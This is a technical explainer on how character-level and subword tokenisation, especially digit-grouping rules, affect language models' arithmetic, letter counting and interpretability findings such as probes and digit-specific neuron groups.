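# Character-level and subword tokenisation: effects on algorithmic tasks and on interpretability

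## What are tokens, and how do character-level and subword schemes differ?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a stretch of text continues. The network computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into units called tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. In character-level tokenisation, every letter, digit, space and punctuation mark is its own token. In subword tokenisation, a token can be anything from one character to a whole word, depending on how often that string occurred in a sample of text. Nearly all large language models now use some form of subword tokenisation (Meister, *TokEval*, 2026).

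The choice between character-level and subword tokens matters a good deal for algorithmic tasks, in which a fixed step-by-step procedure produces the one correct answer. Examples include reversing a string, adding two numbers and counting the letters in a word. These procedures work on single characters, but a subword model receives larger pieces. This also makes it harder to find out which characters the model used, because its internal activations are computed per token.

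### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

The most common subword method is byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a data-compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* to help translation systems handle rare words. Systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not produce any word outside it. A system with a vocabulary of word pieces can nearly always form a new word by combining known pieces.

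The method starts from single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens appears in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever that pair occurs, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the designer chose in advance.

Sennrich and colleagues use a toy corpus that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. That makes 79 characters, drawn from ten letters. The counts here and below exclude the marker they put at the end of each word. At the start, the pairs e–s and s–t each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". A tie goes to the pair that comes first in the list. The first four merges are as follows.

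| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | Tokens left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 70 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 61 |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | 54 |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | 47 |

The vocabulary now has fourteen entries, the ten letters and the four new tokens. The word "low" is now a single token, while "newest" still takes four (n, e, w and est).

To split new text into tokens, the tokeniser breaks it into characters and applies the recorded merges in the order it learned them, as *Between words and characters* (2021) describes. In "lowest", which does not appear in the corpus, the first two merges give l, o, w, est, and the next two give low, est. The vocabulary would also allow the word to be split into lo, w, est or into six single letters. But because the merges run in a fixed order, the tokeniser produces exactly one split for each string, called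 its canonical tokenisation. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) states this property formally.

Tokenisers used in practice differ from the toy example in two ways. First, most start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than characters. UTF-8, the usual storage format, uses one byte for an English letter or digit and up to four for other characters. There are only 256 byte values, so a vocabulary that includes them all can encode any string. Second, the tokeniser splits the text by fixed rules, usually at spaces, before merging begins. Liu, Hayase and colleagues explain in *SuperBPE* (2025) that no merge can cross such a split. "New York" therefore cannot become one token under most schemes, however common it is.

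Real vocabularies are also much larger. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 50,257 entries. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, count 248,077 for Qwen3.8, a recent Chinese model with downloadable weights.

### One word and one number, cut three ways

The table shows how GPT-2's tokeniser splits a word and how GPT-4's splits a number. The word example comes from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), and the number example from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025).

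| Text | Subwords | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Token, ization | T, o, k, e, n, i, z, a, t, i, o, n | 84, 111, 107, 101, 110, 105, 122, 97, 116, 105, 111, 110 |
| 1337 | 133, 7 | 1, 3, 3, 7 | 49, 51, 51, 55 |

In English text, nearly every character is a single byte, but in other scripts a character can take several. The Korean syllable 안, for example, is one character but three bytes. A few models, called byte-level models, take bytes directly as input and don't use learned merges.

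Subword splits can look haphazard because they depend on which strings were frequent in the tokeniser's training text. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, encodes 127 as one token but 677 as two.

Subword vocabularies still include single characters. Zhang and colleagues found that single-byte tokens, mostly digits and punctuation, make up 18% of all tokens in English web text and 36% in mathematical text with Qwen3.8's tokeniser. A subword model's training data therefore contains many single-character tokens, but far fewer ordinary words spelled out letter by letter.

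### From token to vector

A token's number identifies its row in the model's embedding table, which has one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training adjusts. For the input "Tokenization", GPT-2 looks up row 30,642 for "Token" and row 1,634 for "ization", and the rest of the network receives only those two vectors.

A subword model's input doesn't show that "Token" has five letters or begins with T. A character-level model receives this information directly, as five rows in the right order, but a subword model can learn it only indirectly, from regularities in its training text. The same is true of other relations between words. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "dogs". A tokeniser that splits it into "dog" and "s" lets the model reuse what it has learned about "dog", whereas a tokeniser with a separate entry for "dogs"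 represents both the animal and the plural in one vector.

Even when the input does not include a token's spelling, the model may still have it, because the token's vector may have come to encode it during training. Karpathy and Turgutlu, however, attribute language models' trouble with spelling, string reversal and simple arithmetic to tokenisation without qualification. This view is common and is often illustrated with letter-counting mistakes.

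The embedding tables also differ greatly in size. *MiniGPT* (Joseph, 2026) describes a small character-level model trained on Shakespeare, with a vocabulary of 65 characters. The larger version uses a vector of 384 numbers for each character, so its table holds 24,960 numbers. The table in the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, a subword model, has 248,320 rows (a few of them padding) of 5,120 numbers each, or about 1.27 billion numbers.

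### Attention and next-token prediction

After the lookup, the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in the text, then processes each position separately with a small feed-forward network.

Attention works like this. From each token's vector the layer computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to and including i itself, and turns the results into weights:

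a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), where the sum runs over all m ≤ i

Here q and k are the query and key vectors, and d is the number of entries in each. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights for token i add up to one. The layer then averages the value vectors using these weights, adjusts the result, and adds it to token i's vector. Later tokens get no weight because the model has to predict them, and including them would reveal the answer.

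A layer carries out this operation several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The smaller version of Joseph's model has four layers with four heads each.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run from input tokens to these probabilities is a forward pass. In training, the correct answers are the same text shifted by one place. For the input "hell", the correct answers are "ello", with "e" following "h", "l" following "he", and so on. To write new text, the model runs a forward pass, picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats.

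The weights a(i, j) of one head form a table called the attention map. Here is an invented map for "hell" in a character-level model, with one row for each token the head is processing.

| | h | e | l | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **h** | 1.00 | | | |
| **e** | 0.30 | 0.70 | | |
| **l** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| **l** | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The bottom row shows that, at the final l, this head puts 45% of its attention weight on the e. Joseph's smaller model would produce sixteen such maps for the same four letters. If a tokeniser encoded "hell" as one token, each map would shrink to a single cell containing 1.00, and would no longer show which letter had mattered.

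### Why subwords became standard

The main reason is that longer sequences take more computation. An attention map for n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 filled cells, so the work of attention grows roughly with the square of the length. Zhang and colleagues measured 4.43 bytes per token for Qwen3.8 on English web text. At that rate, a 44,300-byte document becomes 10,000 subword tokens, and each attention head in each layer computes about 50 million weights. With one token per byte, it computes about 981 million, nearly twenty times as many. Feed-forward computation grows in proportion to length, so it increases by a factor of 4.43. Generating text also takes 4.43 times as many forward passes, because each new token requires one.

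When a tokeniser splits text into more tokens, a model trained on a fixed number of tokens covers less text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that were alike in design and starting values but used different tokenisers, each on about 100 billion tokens. This amounted to 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the model with Google's Gemma-2 tokeniser.

Character-level tokenisation may also make learning harder. Sennrich and colleagues pointed out that longer sequences increase the distance over which a network has to carry information. A character-level model must learn from scratch that t, h and e often occur together, whereas a subword tokeniser has already grouped them.

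These savings have limits. Liu and colleagues found that compression from ordinary byte-pair encoding levels off at a vocabulary of around 50,000 and reaches only 4.45 bytes per token at 200,000. As long as merges cannot cross spaces, it cannot exceed 4.68 bytes per token, the average word length in their text. The savings also vary by language. In Amharic, Qwen3.8's tokeniser averages 1.90 bytes per token, and 45% of the tokens are fragments of characters, so the model already works in bytes for much of that text.

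The case for subwords is therefore strong for ordinary prose in well-covered languages, but it has little to do with whether a model can reverse a string.

### How current models cut digits

Numbers are the main exception to splitting text by frequency. Designers usually set a rule for digits before any merging starts. Recent models use different rules, which split the number 1234567 as follows.

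| Rule | Tokens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One digit at a time | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Qwen3.8, LLM-jp-4, Gemma-2 |
| Groups of up to three, from the left | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-4o, Llama-3.2, probably Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Groups of up to three, from the right | 1, 234, 567 | Arcee Trinity Large |

Zhang and colleagues confirm that Qwen3.8 splits numbers into single digits, and report that MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, another recent Chinese model, uses groups of up to three. LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model, also uses single digits, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's open-weight models and the newer versions of Meta's Llama have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits.

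For Anthropic's Claude, the evidence is indirect. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) lengthened a number one digit at a time and recorded the token count that Anthropic's interface returned. The count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on up to the fortieth. This is consistent with grouping digits in threes from the left, although the count alone cannot show where the boundaries fall.

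The direction in which digits are grouped changes what a token stands for. If they are grouped in threes from the left, the token 123 means 123 thousand in 123456 but 1.23 million in 1234567. If they are grouped from the right, each three-digit group lines up with the ones, thousands or millions. The developers of Arcee's Trinity Large model chose grouping from the right for this reason, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites earlier evidence that it improves arithmetic.

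### Training a model and looking inside it

Pre-training is the first and by far the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on a narrower set of examples, such as a few thousand addition problems. The designer fixes the tokeniser before pre-training, and the embedding table has one row for each token in the tokeniser's vocabulary. Fine-tuning normally starts with the same tokeniser and embedding table.

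Researchers often study what a model has learned with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the vectors it computes during a forward pass) to test whether they contain some piece of information. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) used a probe to predict the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 3 and so on up to 10, given only the embedding of a number that GPT-2 represents as a single token. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 99.9 for division by 10 and −3.5 for division by 3. The remainder after division by 10 is the number's last digit, so the embedding of a multi-digit token can contain information about one of its characters, even though the input does not list those characters separately.

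A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, in which they change an activation during a forward pass and observe the effect on the output. Suppose a model answers 7 to "3+4". A researcher records the activation at the first digit while the model processes "5+4", then writes it into the same place during a run on "3+4". If the answer changes to 9, the model was relying on that activation for the value of the first number. If the answer stays at 7, the model is getting the number from somewhere else, even if a probe can read it from that activation.

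## How does tokenisation change where a task's information sits?

A model that adds two numbers has to find the relevant digits among its input tokens, combine them and write the answer one token at a time. Even when the text stays the same, tokenisation changes which input tokens each output token depends on, how much information each of those input tokens carries, and how much computation the model has to finish in one forward pass.

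In *Attend or Perish*, Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a set of algorithmic tasks that lists, for every output token, the earlier tokens a correct solution depends on. They split all their examples into single characters because other tokenisation schemes "wildly change the nature of the task".

Tokenisation changes where a task's information sits through three effects that are easy to confuse. The first is hidden content, where a token contains several characters that the input does not list separately. The second is misaligned boundaries, where tokens in the question and the answer cover different parts of the problem, such as different decimal places. The third is work per step, which is how much the model has to compute before it can write the next token. A single addition problem can show the difference between them.

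### One addition, cut three ways

The table works through 8765 + 4321 = 13086 as an illustration.

| Tokenisation | Input tokens | Output token | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threes from the left | 876, 5 + 432, 1 | 130 | 876 and 432, and sometimes a carry from 5 + 1 |
| | | 86 | the last digits of 876 and 432, and 5 + 1 |
| Threes from the right | 8, 765 + 4, 321 | 13 | 8 + 4, and whether 765 + 321 reaches 1,000 |
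| | | 086 | 765 + 321 |
| Single digits, ones first | 5, 6, 7, 8 + 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 5 + 1 |
| | | 8 | 6 + 2, carry 0 |
| | | 0 | 7 + 3, carry 0 |
| | | 3 | 8 + 4, carry 1 |
| | | 1 | carry 1 |

Grouping digits from the left splits 8765 + 4321 = 13086 into 876|5 + 432|1 = 130|86. The token 876 stands for 876 tens, but the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its first token, 130, stands for 130 hundreds. The model therefore can't produce that token just by adding 876 and 432. Their sum is 1308, and the final 8 belongs in the next token, together with the 6 from 5 + 1.

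The boundaries can also shift with the answer. The sum 8765 + 1234 gives 999|9, which lines up with the input, but 8765 + 1235 gives 100|00, which no longer lines up.

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, every token keeps its place value. To add 8765 and 4321, the model adds 765 and 321 to get 1086, keeps 086 and carries 1 into 8 + 4. This is the only carry that crosses a token boundary. However, the model writes 13 before 086, so it has to compute the carry before writing the group that produces it.

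Using single-digit tokens and starting from the ones also removes this difficulty. The carry isn't written out, but the model can recover it from the previous column. A carry occurred exactly when that column's output digit is smaller than the sum of its two input digits. In the third column, 7 + 3 is 10 and the output digit is 0, so there is a carry. Each new digit therefore depends on at most five earlier tokens, however long the numbers are.

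### Hidden content

A random digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information, and a random three-digit token carries log₂ 1000 ≈ 9.97 bits, three times as much. Grouping digits loses no information, but it puts all three digits in one position. To write 86 in the left-grouped example, the model needs the 6 from 876 but not the 8 or the 7. Attention can fetch the vector for 876, and the network then has to extract the 6 from it.

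Counting letters shows the same effect without any arithmetic. To count the letter a in "banana" from characters, a model needs only one rule, which is to add one whenever the token is the letter being counted. The six tokens then contribute 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. If a tokeniser instead splits the word into "ban" and "ana" (an invented split), the model must have learned that "ban" contributes 1 and "ana" contributes 2, because neither count can be worked out from the token numbers. For the 248,077 vocabulary entries of Qwen3.8 and the 26 letters of the English alphabet, that makes about 6.45 million counts, most of them zero. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives formal results on counting how often a whole token occurs, not the letters inside it.

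A model may still recover information that tokenisation hides. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, studied models that receive a number such as 347 as one token, and found largely separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds. In one example, they took the activations of the "ones" group from an addition whose answer ends in 3 and inserted them into 347 + 231, which changed the answer from 578 to 573.

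Information becomes harder to recover from embeddings as tokens get longer. *Convergent Evolution* compared two tokenisers on six-digit addition. With three-digit tokens, a probe could use a number's embedding to find its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. When most numbers were single six-digit tokens, the embeddings showed no such structure.

### Misaligned boundaries

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that if a tokeniser groups digits from the right in blocks of c, a sum in base p becomes a sum in base pᶜ, with each token as one digit. With three decimal digits per group, 44505 + 9416 = 53921 becomes 44|505 + 9|416 = 53|921, a two-column addition in base 1000.

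This lets them prove their theorems for single digits and extend the results to any fixed group size. One theorem shows that a transformer running at standard numerical precision can add numbers of any length with a fixed number of layers and a fixed vector length. It guarantees that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. The proof also assumes that digits are grouped from the right, whereas GPT-4 and Llama 3 group them from the left.

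Grouping from the left has no such description, because place values shift with the length of the number. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, ran into this problem when they built a calculator module into Llama 3.1. The hundreds digit is the first digit of the third token in 123|456|789, but the last digit of the second token in 123|456|78, so the model has to know the length of the whole number to find it.

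Dietz and Klakow first gave the calculator a fixed slot for each place value, starting from the ones. In many cases this version failed to converge or did no better than an ordinary fine-tuned model. They then assigned the slots starting from the leading digit, to match the tokeniser, and the calculator reached 98% to 99% accuracy. Both versions read the same three-digit tokens, so content hidden inside the tokens can't explain the difference.

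Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, saw a similar pattern in GPT-3.5. With left grouping, its errors were concentrated in sums whose answer has more digits than either number, such as 8765 + 4321.

### Work per step

If a model learned addition as a table of cases, one step with single-digit tokens would need 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, because each digit has ten possible values and the carry is 0 or 1. With three-digit tokens aligned from the right, one step would need 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2,000,000 entries.

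The size of the table affects how much training data the model needs. Ten thousand random three-digit additions contain 30,000 columns of digits, so each of the 200 cases appears about 150 times on average. The same examples cover at most 1% of the million possible pairs of three-digit tokens. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that their models learned from fewer examples in base 10 than in base 100 or 1000. They offer a similar explanation, that each token appears at least ten times as often in base 10. The advantage mostly disappeared when they fine-tuned pre-trained models instead of training from scratch.

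Both counts are upper limits, since a network that learns the rule behind the table doesn't have to store every entry. The separate neuron groups for ones, tens and hundreds suggest that large models learn much of that rule.

The size of the output tokens itself affects the training signal. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, point out that training scores a model on one output token at a time. If the answer 578 is split into three tokens, a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right at each step, compared with one in a thousand if the answer is a single token. The overall odds are the same, but with separate digits the model gets an error signal for each digit. If it answers 573 as a single token, the whole answer is scored as wrong, with no signal that the first two digits were right.

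Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit addition, with the digits in reverse order, to separate the effects of input and output tokenisation. They tested all four combinations of digit and whole-number tokens for input and output. Models with the same kind of output token had similar training curves, whichever input tokens they used. The researchers conclude that output tokenisation drives the difference.

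Their best training runs support that conclusion less clearly. With each number as a single token in both the input and output, accuracy was 85.3%. Splitting only the input into digits raised it to 98.9%, so the input mattered as well.

#### The order of the digits

Even when each digit is its own token, a step can require a lot of computation if the model writes the highest digit first. The inputs in 8765 + 1234 = 9999 and 8765 + 1235 = 10000 differ only in the last digit, yet the first digit of the answer changes from 9 to 1. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) states a lemma that any procedure that outputs the highest digit first needs access to every digit of both numbers from the start. A second lemma states that a procedure starting from the ones digit needs only two digits and a carry at each step.

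When a model adds two numbers, looking one digit ahead is enough about 90% of the time. The carry out of a column depends on the columns below it only if the column's two digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Gemma and Mistral, which write one digit at a time, may look only one digit ahead. Just before these models wrote the hundreds digit of an answer, a probe could read little about the ones digit. In Llama 3, which has to write all three digits as one token, a probe could read all three.

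Larger digit groups make the carry easier to determine. With three-digit groups, looking one token ahead settles the carry unless the two groups there add up to exactly 999, which happens only once in a thousand for random groups.

When Baeumel and colleagues retrained their models to write the highest digit first, a probe could predict the second digit more accurately before the model had written anything. For the model with digit tokens on both sides, the probe's accuracy rose from 11%, about chance, to 29%. The model had to work out part of the second digit to get the first one right, even though the training loss for the first digit does not depend directly on the second.

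A model may not learn a simple procedure even when one exists. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers. The models learned the digits in a different order from the one people use, even when the output started with the ones digit.

### When a small edit moves the boundaries

The digit groups above follow fixed rules, but in ordinary text the same word can become different tokens depending on what surrounds it. Many vocabularies have two entries for a common word, one with a space in front and one without. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "February", whose two versions have different token IDs and separate vectors. A model has to learn the spelling of each version separately.

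In program code, changing the spacing or renaming a variable can move token boundaries without changing what the program does. Li, Deng and Nie (2025) made such changes in *TokDrift* and found that they could substantially alter the behaviour of nine code models, some with more than 30 billion parameters.

A prompt that stops in the middle of a usual token causes a more serious problem. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted the small model OLMo2-1B with "Hello wor", and it assigned "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005. Given only "Hello", it assigned "world" (with its leading space) a probability of 0.03, about 60 times as high. The cause is canonical tokenisation, which always encodes "world" here as one token, so the model never saw "wor" followed by "ld" in training.

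A single space at the end of a prompt can have the same effect. In an example from *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024), it stops a model from completing a proverb correctly.

English speakers can mostly avoid the problem by ending a prompt after a complete word, with no space, but this doesn't always work in other languages or in code. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the end of a word falls inside a token. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, this happened at 14% to 25% of word boundaries, depending on the tokeniser. The German word "Eigelb" (egg yolk) consists of "Ei" and "gelb", but one tokeniser splits it into "E", "igel" and "b". In code, more than half of punctuation marks ended inside a longer token with every tokeniser except Gemma's.

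Hayase and colleagues bound how far this instability reaches, using an earlier proof that byte-pair encoding has to look only a fixed distance ahead to choose its next token. Text further than that from the end of a prompt keeps its tokens, whatever comes next. Rules for grouping digits can break this pattern. If a tokeniser groups digits from the right, adding an 8 to the end of 1|234|567 moves every boundary in the number, giving 12|345|678.

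With character-level tokenisation, an edit changes only the tokens for the edited characters. Altıntaş and colleagues found their byte-level model substantially more robust to misspellings and similar changes than models with standard subword tokenisers. A model with TokenMonster, an unusual tokeniser that looks ahead and revises its splits, was also substantially more robust, so stability doesn't require single characters or bytes.

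### What single characters cost

Character-level tokenisation leaves no characters hidden inside a larger token, but it makes the sequence longer. The prompt "8765+4321=" takes ten tokens when each digit is its own token and six when digits are grouped in threes. With single digits, the model needs five forward passes to produce the answer instead of two, and each pass is another chance to make a mistake.

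Character-level tokenisation is a greater disadvantage for tasks that depend on meaning. The model's early layers have to combine letters, each of which also occurs in many unrelated words, into a representation of the whole word. A subword model starts with tokens that are closer to whole words, but it has to recover the letters from them when a task is about spelling.

*Lost in Tokenization* (Bechler-Speicher and Yehudai, 2026) proves a trade-off of this kind for transformers that process graphs, meaning networks of points and links. It shows that a computation that needs few layers under one tokenisation can need many more under another, and that no single scheme suits every task. Its theorems do not cover text.

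Longer sequences can also help, because every extra token gives the network another position to compute at. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that filler tokens such as "..." allow a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision to compute functions it otherwise could not. A model can also use extra tokens to write down intermediate results and read them back, although *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) argues that tokenisation can lose some of the information the model needs to carry from one step to the next.

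Some apparent benefits of better boundaries may therefore come from having more tokens. Singh and Strouse tested this with GPT-3.5. Using commas to group digits from the right had improved addition but also made the sequences longer, so they tried adding tokens in other ways. One test used separators that kept the grouping from the left, and another put extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither raised accuracy to the level of grouping from the right, so the extra tokens alone don't account for the improvement.

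## How do digit tokens change arithmetic and the method a model uses for it?

How a tokeniser splits numbers affects how often a model adds correctly, and probably also the method it uses. Accuracy is easier to measure than method, and the best-known figures come from OpenAI's models of March 2023.

### Commas in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes from the left. Singh and Strouse wanted to test the same models with groups from the right, but OpenAI's interface accepts text, not tokens, so they put commas in the numbers. No token in the vocabulary mixes digits and commas, so 8,302,080 has to split into 8, 302 and 080, with the commas as separate tokens.

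The test had 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, and each prompt began with eight solved examples.

| Model (March 2023) | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Familiarity with commas, the usual separator in large numbers in English, can't explain much of the gain. When Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, accuracy hardly changed, even though few people write numbers like 8#302#080.

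A larger test used 1,300 sums. With digits grouped from the left, GPT-3.5 still got 94% right on the 900 sums whose answer was no longer than the longer of the two numbers, but only 8.25% on the 400 whose answer had an extra digit.

In nearly all the wrong answers to those 400 sums, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. For example, grouping digits from the left splits 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 into 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36. As in 8765 + 4321, the first tokens add up to a number one digit too long for a token (1183, with the carry), so the fourth digit, 3, moves into the answer's second token.

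Many of the errors in the fourth digit were larger than the off-by-one error that a forgotten carry would cause, and accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of carries in a sum. Singh and Strouse suspect that the misaligned tokens caused the errors. They take the regularity of the errors as a sign that the model follows a systematic procedure, though they did not identify it.

When digits were grouped into tokens from the right, GPT-3.5 made only 25 errors in the 1,300 sums. In 24 of them, the last digit of a token was off by one. That digit is where a carry from the group to its right would be added.

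GPT-3.5 could also fix the digit grouping itself. Singh and Strouse gave it numbers without commas, along with solved examples that copied out the problem with commas before answering. It then did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Adding commas only to the answer helped less, so the grouping of the input mattered too.

Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. The gap between the two groupings was smaller in GPT-4 and much smaller by the June 2023 version, but it widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models overcome an awkward grouping more easily, and that Turbo is smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so this remains a guess.

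### Single digits against longer tokens

To find out which number tokens work best, Singh and Strouse proposed training one architecture on one dataset several times, changing only how the tokeniser splits numbers. This was too expensive for them, and they also noted that models trained on the same number of tokens would see different amounts of text.

Smaller experiments mostly favour single-digit tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled comparisons from 2024 in which these tokens consistently gave better arithmetic. Zhou, Wang and colleagues' base 10 results also favour them, at least for models trained from scratch.

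In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues' small models reached 100% accuracy on three-digit addition when both the input and the answer used single-digit tokens, and 85.3% when both used whole-number tokens. With single-digit tokens only in the answer, accuracy was 98.6%, about the same as with them only in the input.

Long tokens can also beat single-digit tokens if the model receives their value in a usable form. An ordinary vocabulary gives 346 and 347 unrelated rows in the embedding table, so the model has to learn from data that the numbers are consecutive. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tests BitToken, which represents each number as one token with a vector built from the number's bits. The table compares BitToken's scores with those of single-digit tokens in one of the training mixes. The scores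 measure how close the answers are to the correct ones, and 1 is the best score.

| Task | Single digits | BitToken |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Multiplication | 0.797 | 0.985 |
| Division | 0.550 | 0.983 |
| Mean of several numbers | 0.779 | 0.381 |

Single-digit tokens and BitToken do equally well on addition. BitToken does far better on multiplication and division, while single-digit tokens do much better on calculating means. The problem with ordinary multi-digit tokens may therefore be their arbitrary embeddings more than their length.

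Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways, and some have changed their method. In Singh and Strouse's survey, Claude 2.1 split numbers according to the frequency of digit strings, but newer Claude models probably group digits in threes.

Digit tokenisation makes little difference to accuracy on short sums. Llama 3 8B, which has three-digit tokens, scored 100% on a set of three-digit additions, and Gemma 2 9B, which has single-digit tokens, scored 98.5%. Models that write out their working before they answer can also regroup the digits as they do so, as GPT-3.5 did when prompted. The 2023 accuracies are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but they are still good evidence that token boundaries can cause errors.

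Published benchmarks are little help today in measuring how digit tokens affect arithmetic. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models they tested split numbers into tokens. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens, without mentioning the difference.

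### Separate neurons for separate digits

Baeumel and colleagues found in *Modular Arithmetic* that some models have separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds. They studied three models with multi-digit tokens (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B) and one with single-digit tokens (Gemma 2 9B). None had extra training on arithmetic or instructions.

The researchers ran 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions through each model. Every number and answer had three digits, and no column involved a carry. They recorded the activations of feed-forward neurons at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

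They then sorted the problems by the pair of digits in one column. The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the ones column, so they belong to the same class. A neuron that helps to add the ones should respond similarly to all three, and differently to a sum with 2 + 4 in that column. The Fisher score measures this. In its usual form it is

F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Here n_c is the number of problems in class c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that class, and μ is the neuron's mean activation over all problems. A neuron was in the ones group if its score for the ones column exceeded a threshold, and likewise for tens and hundreds.

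The search covered only the layers in which the numbers have already reached the last position. To find these layers, the researchers swapped the output of each attention layer between two runs and checked which swaps changed the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the second number arrives at layer 15 and the first at layer 16. In an average layer of this model, about 60% of the feed-forward neurons belonged to one of the groups.

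A high Fisher score shows only that a neuron's activity varies with a digit. To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers took a group's activations from one sum and inserted them into another, over 200 pairs of sums. If the groups are independent, inserting the hundreds group should produce a hybrid answer in which only the hundreds digit changes. For addition, the table gives the rise in the probability of the expected hybrid, in percentage points, followed by the share of problems in which the model switched from the correct answer to that hybrid.

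| Model | Ones group | Tens group | Hundreds group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30.9 points, 51% | 22.8 points, 33% | 45.6 points, 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.2 points, 24% | 17.7 points, 15% | 29.7 points, 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27.8 points, 44% | 42.6 points, 54% | 37.4 points, 51.5% |

In each case, the probability of the expected answer rose far more than that of any other combination of old and new digits. With the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.23% to 45.79%.

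The separation is far from perfect, though. When the researchers replaced the ones group in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 78.9 points, but the expected answer gained only 30.9 of them. Another 10.6 went to answers in which the tens digit also changed, and about 30 went to outputs that did not combine the two answers. These figures are best cases, because the researchers tried seven thresholds and reported the most effective one for each group.

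Carries seem to depend on something else. In one test, inserting the ones group from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231 = 578 raised the probability of 572 much more than that of 582. The source sum has 7 + 5 = 12 in its ones column, so a model that moved the carry along with the digit would answer 582. The insertion therefore changed the ones digit but mostly did not transfer the carry.

#### Why Gemma looked different

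Gemma 2 must generate 578 as three tokens, starting with the 5. Just before it generated the 5, the group of neurons for the hundreds digit made up 70% to 90% of the feed-forward neurons in each layer, through to the last layer. The tens group was large from layer 28 to layer 31 and then shrank sharply, and no neuron qualified for a ones group.

Baeumel and colleagues argue that Gemma and Llama have learned different tasks, because Llama has to produce 578 in one forward pass, while Gemma has to produce only the 5 in its first. Gemma's short-lived tens group may check for a carry, which would fit the finding in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models like Gemma look only one digit ahead.

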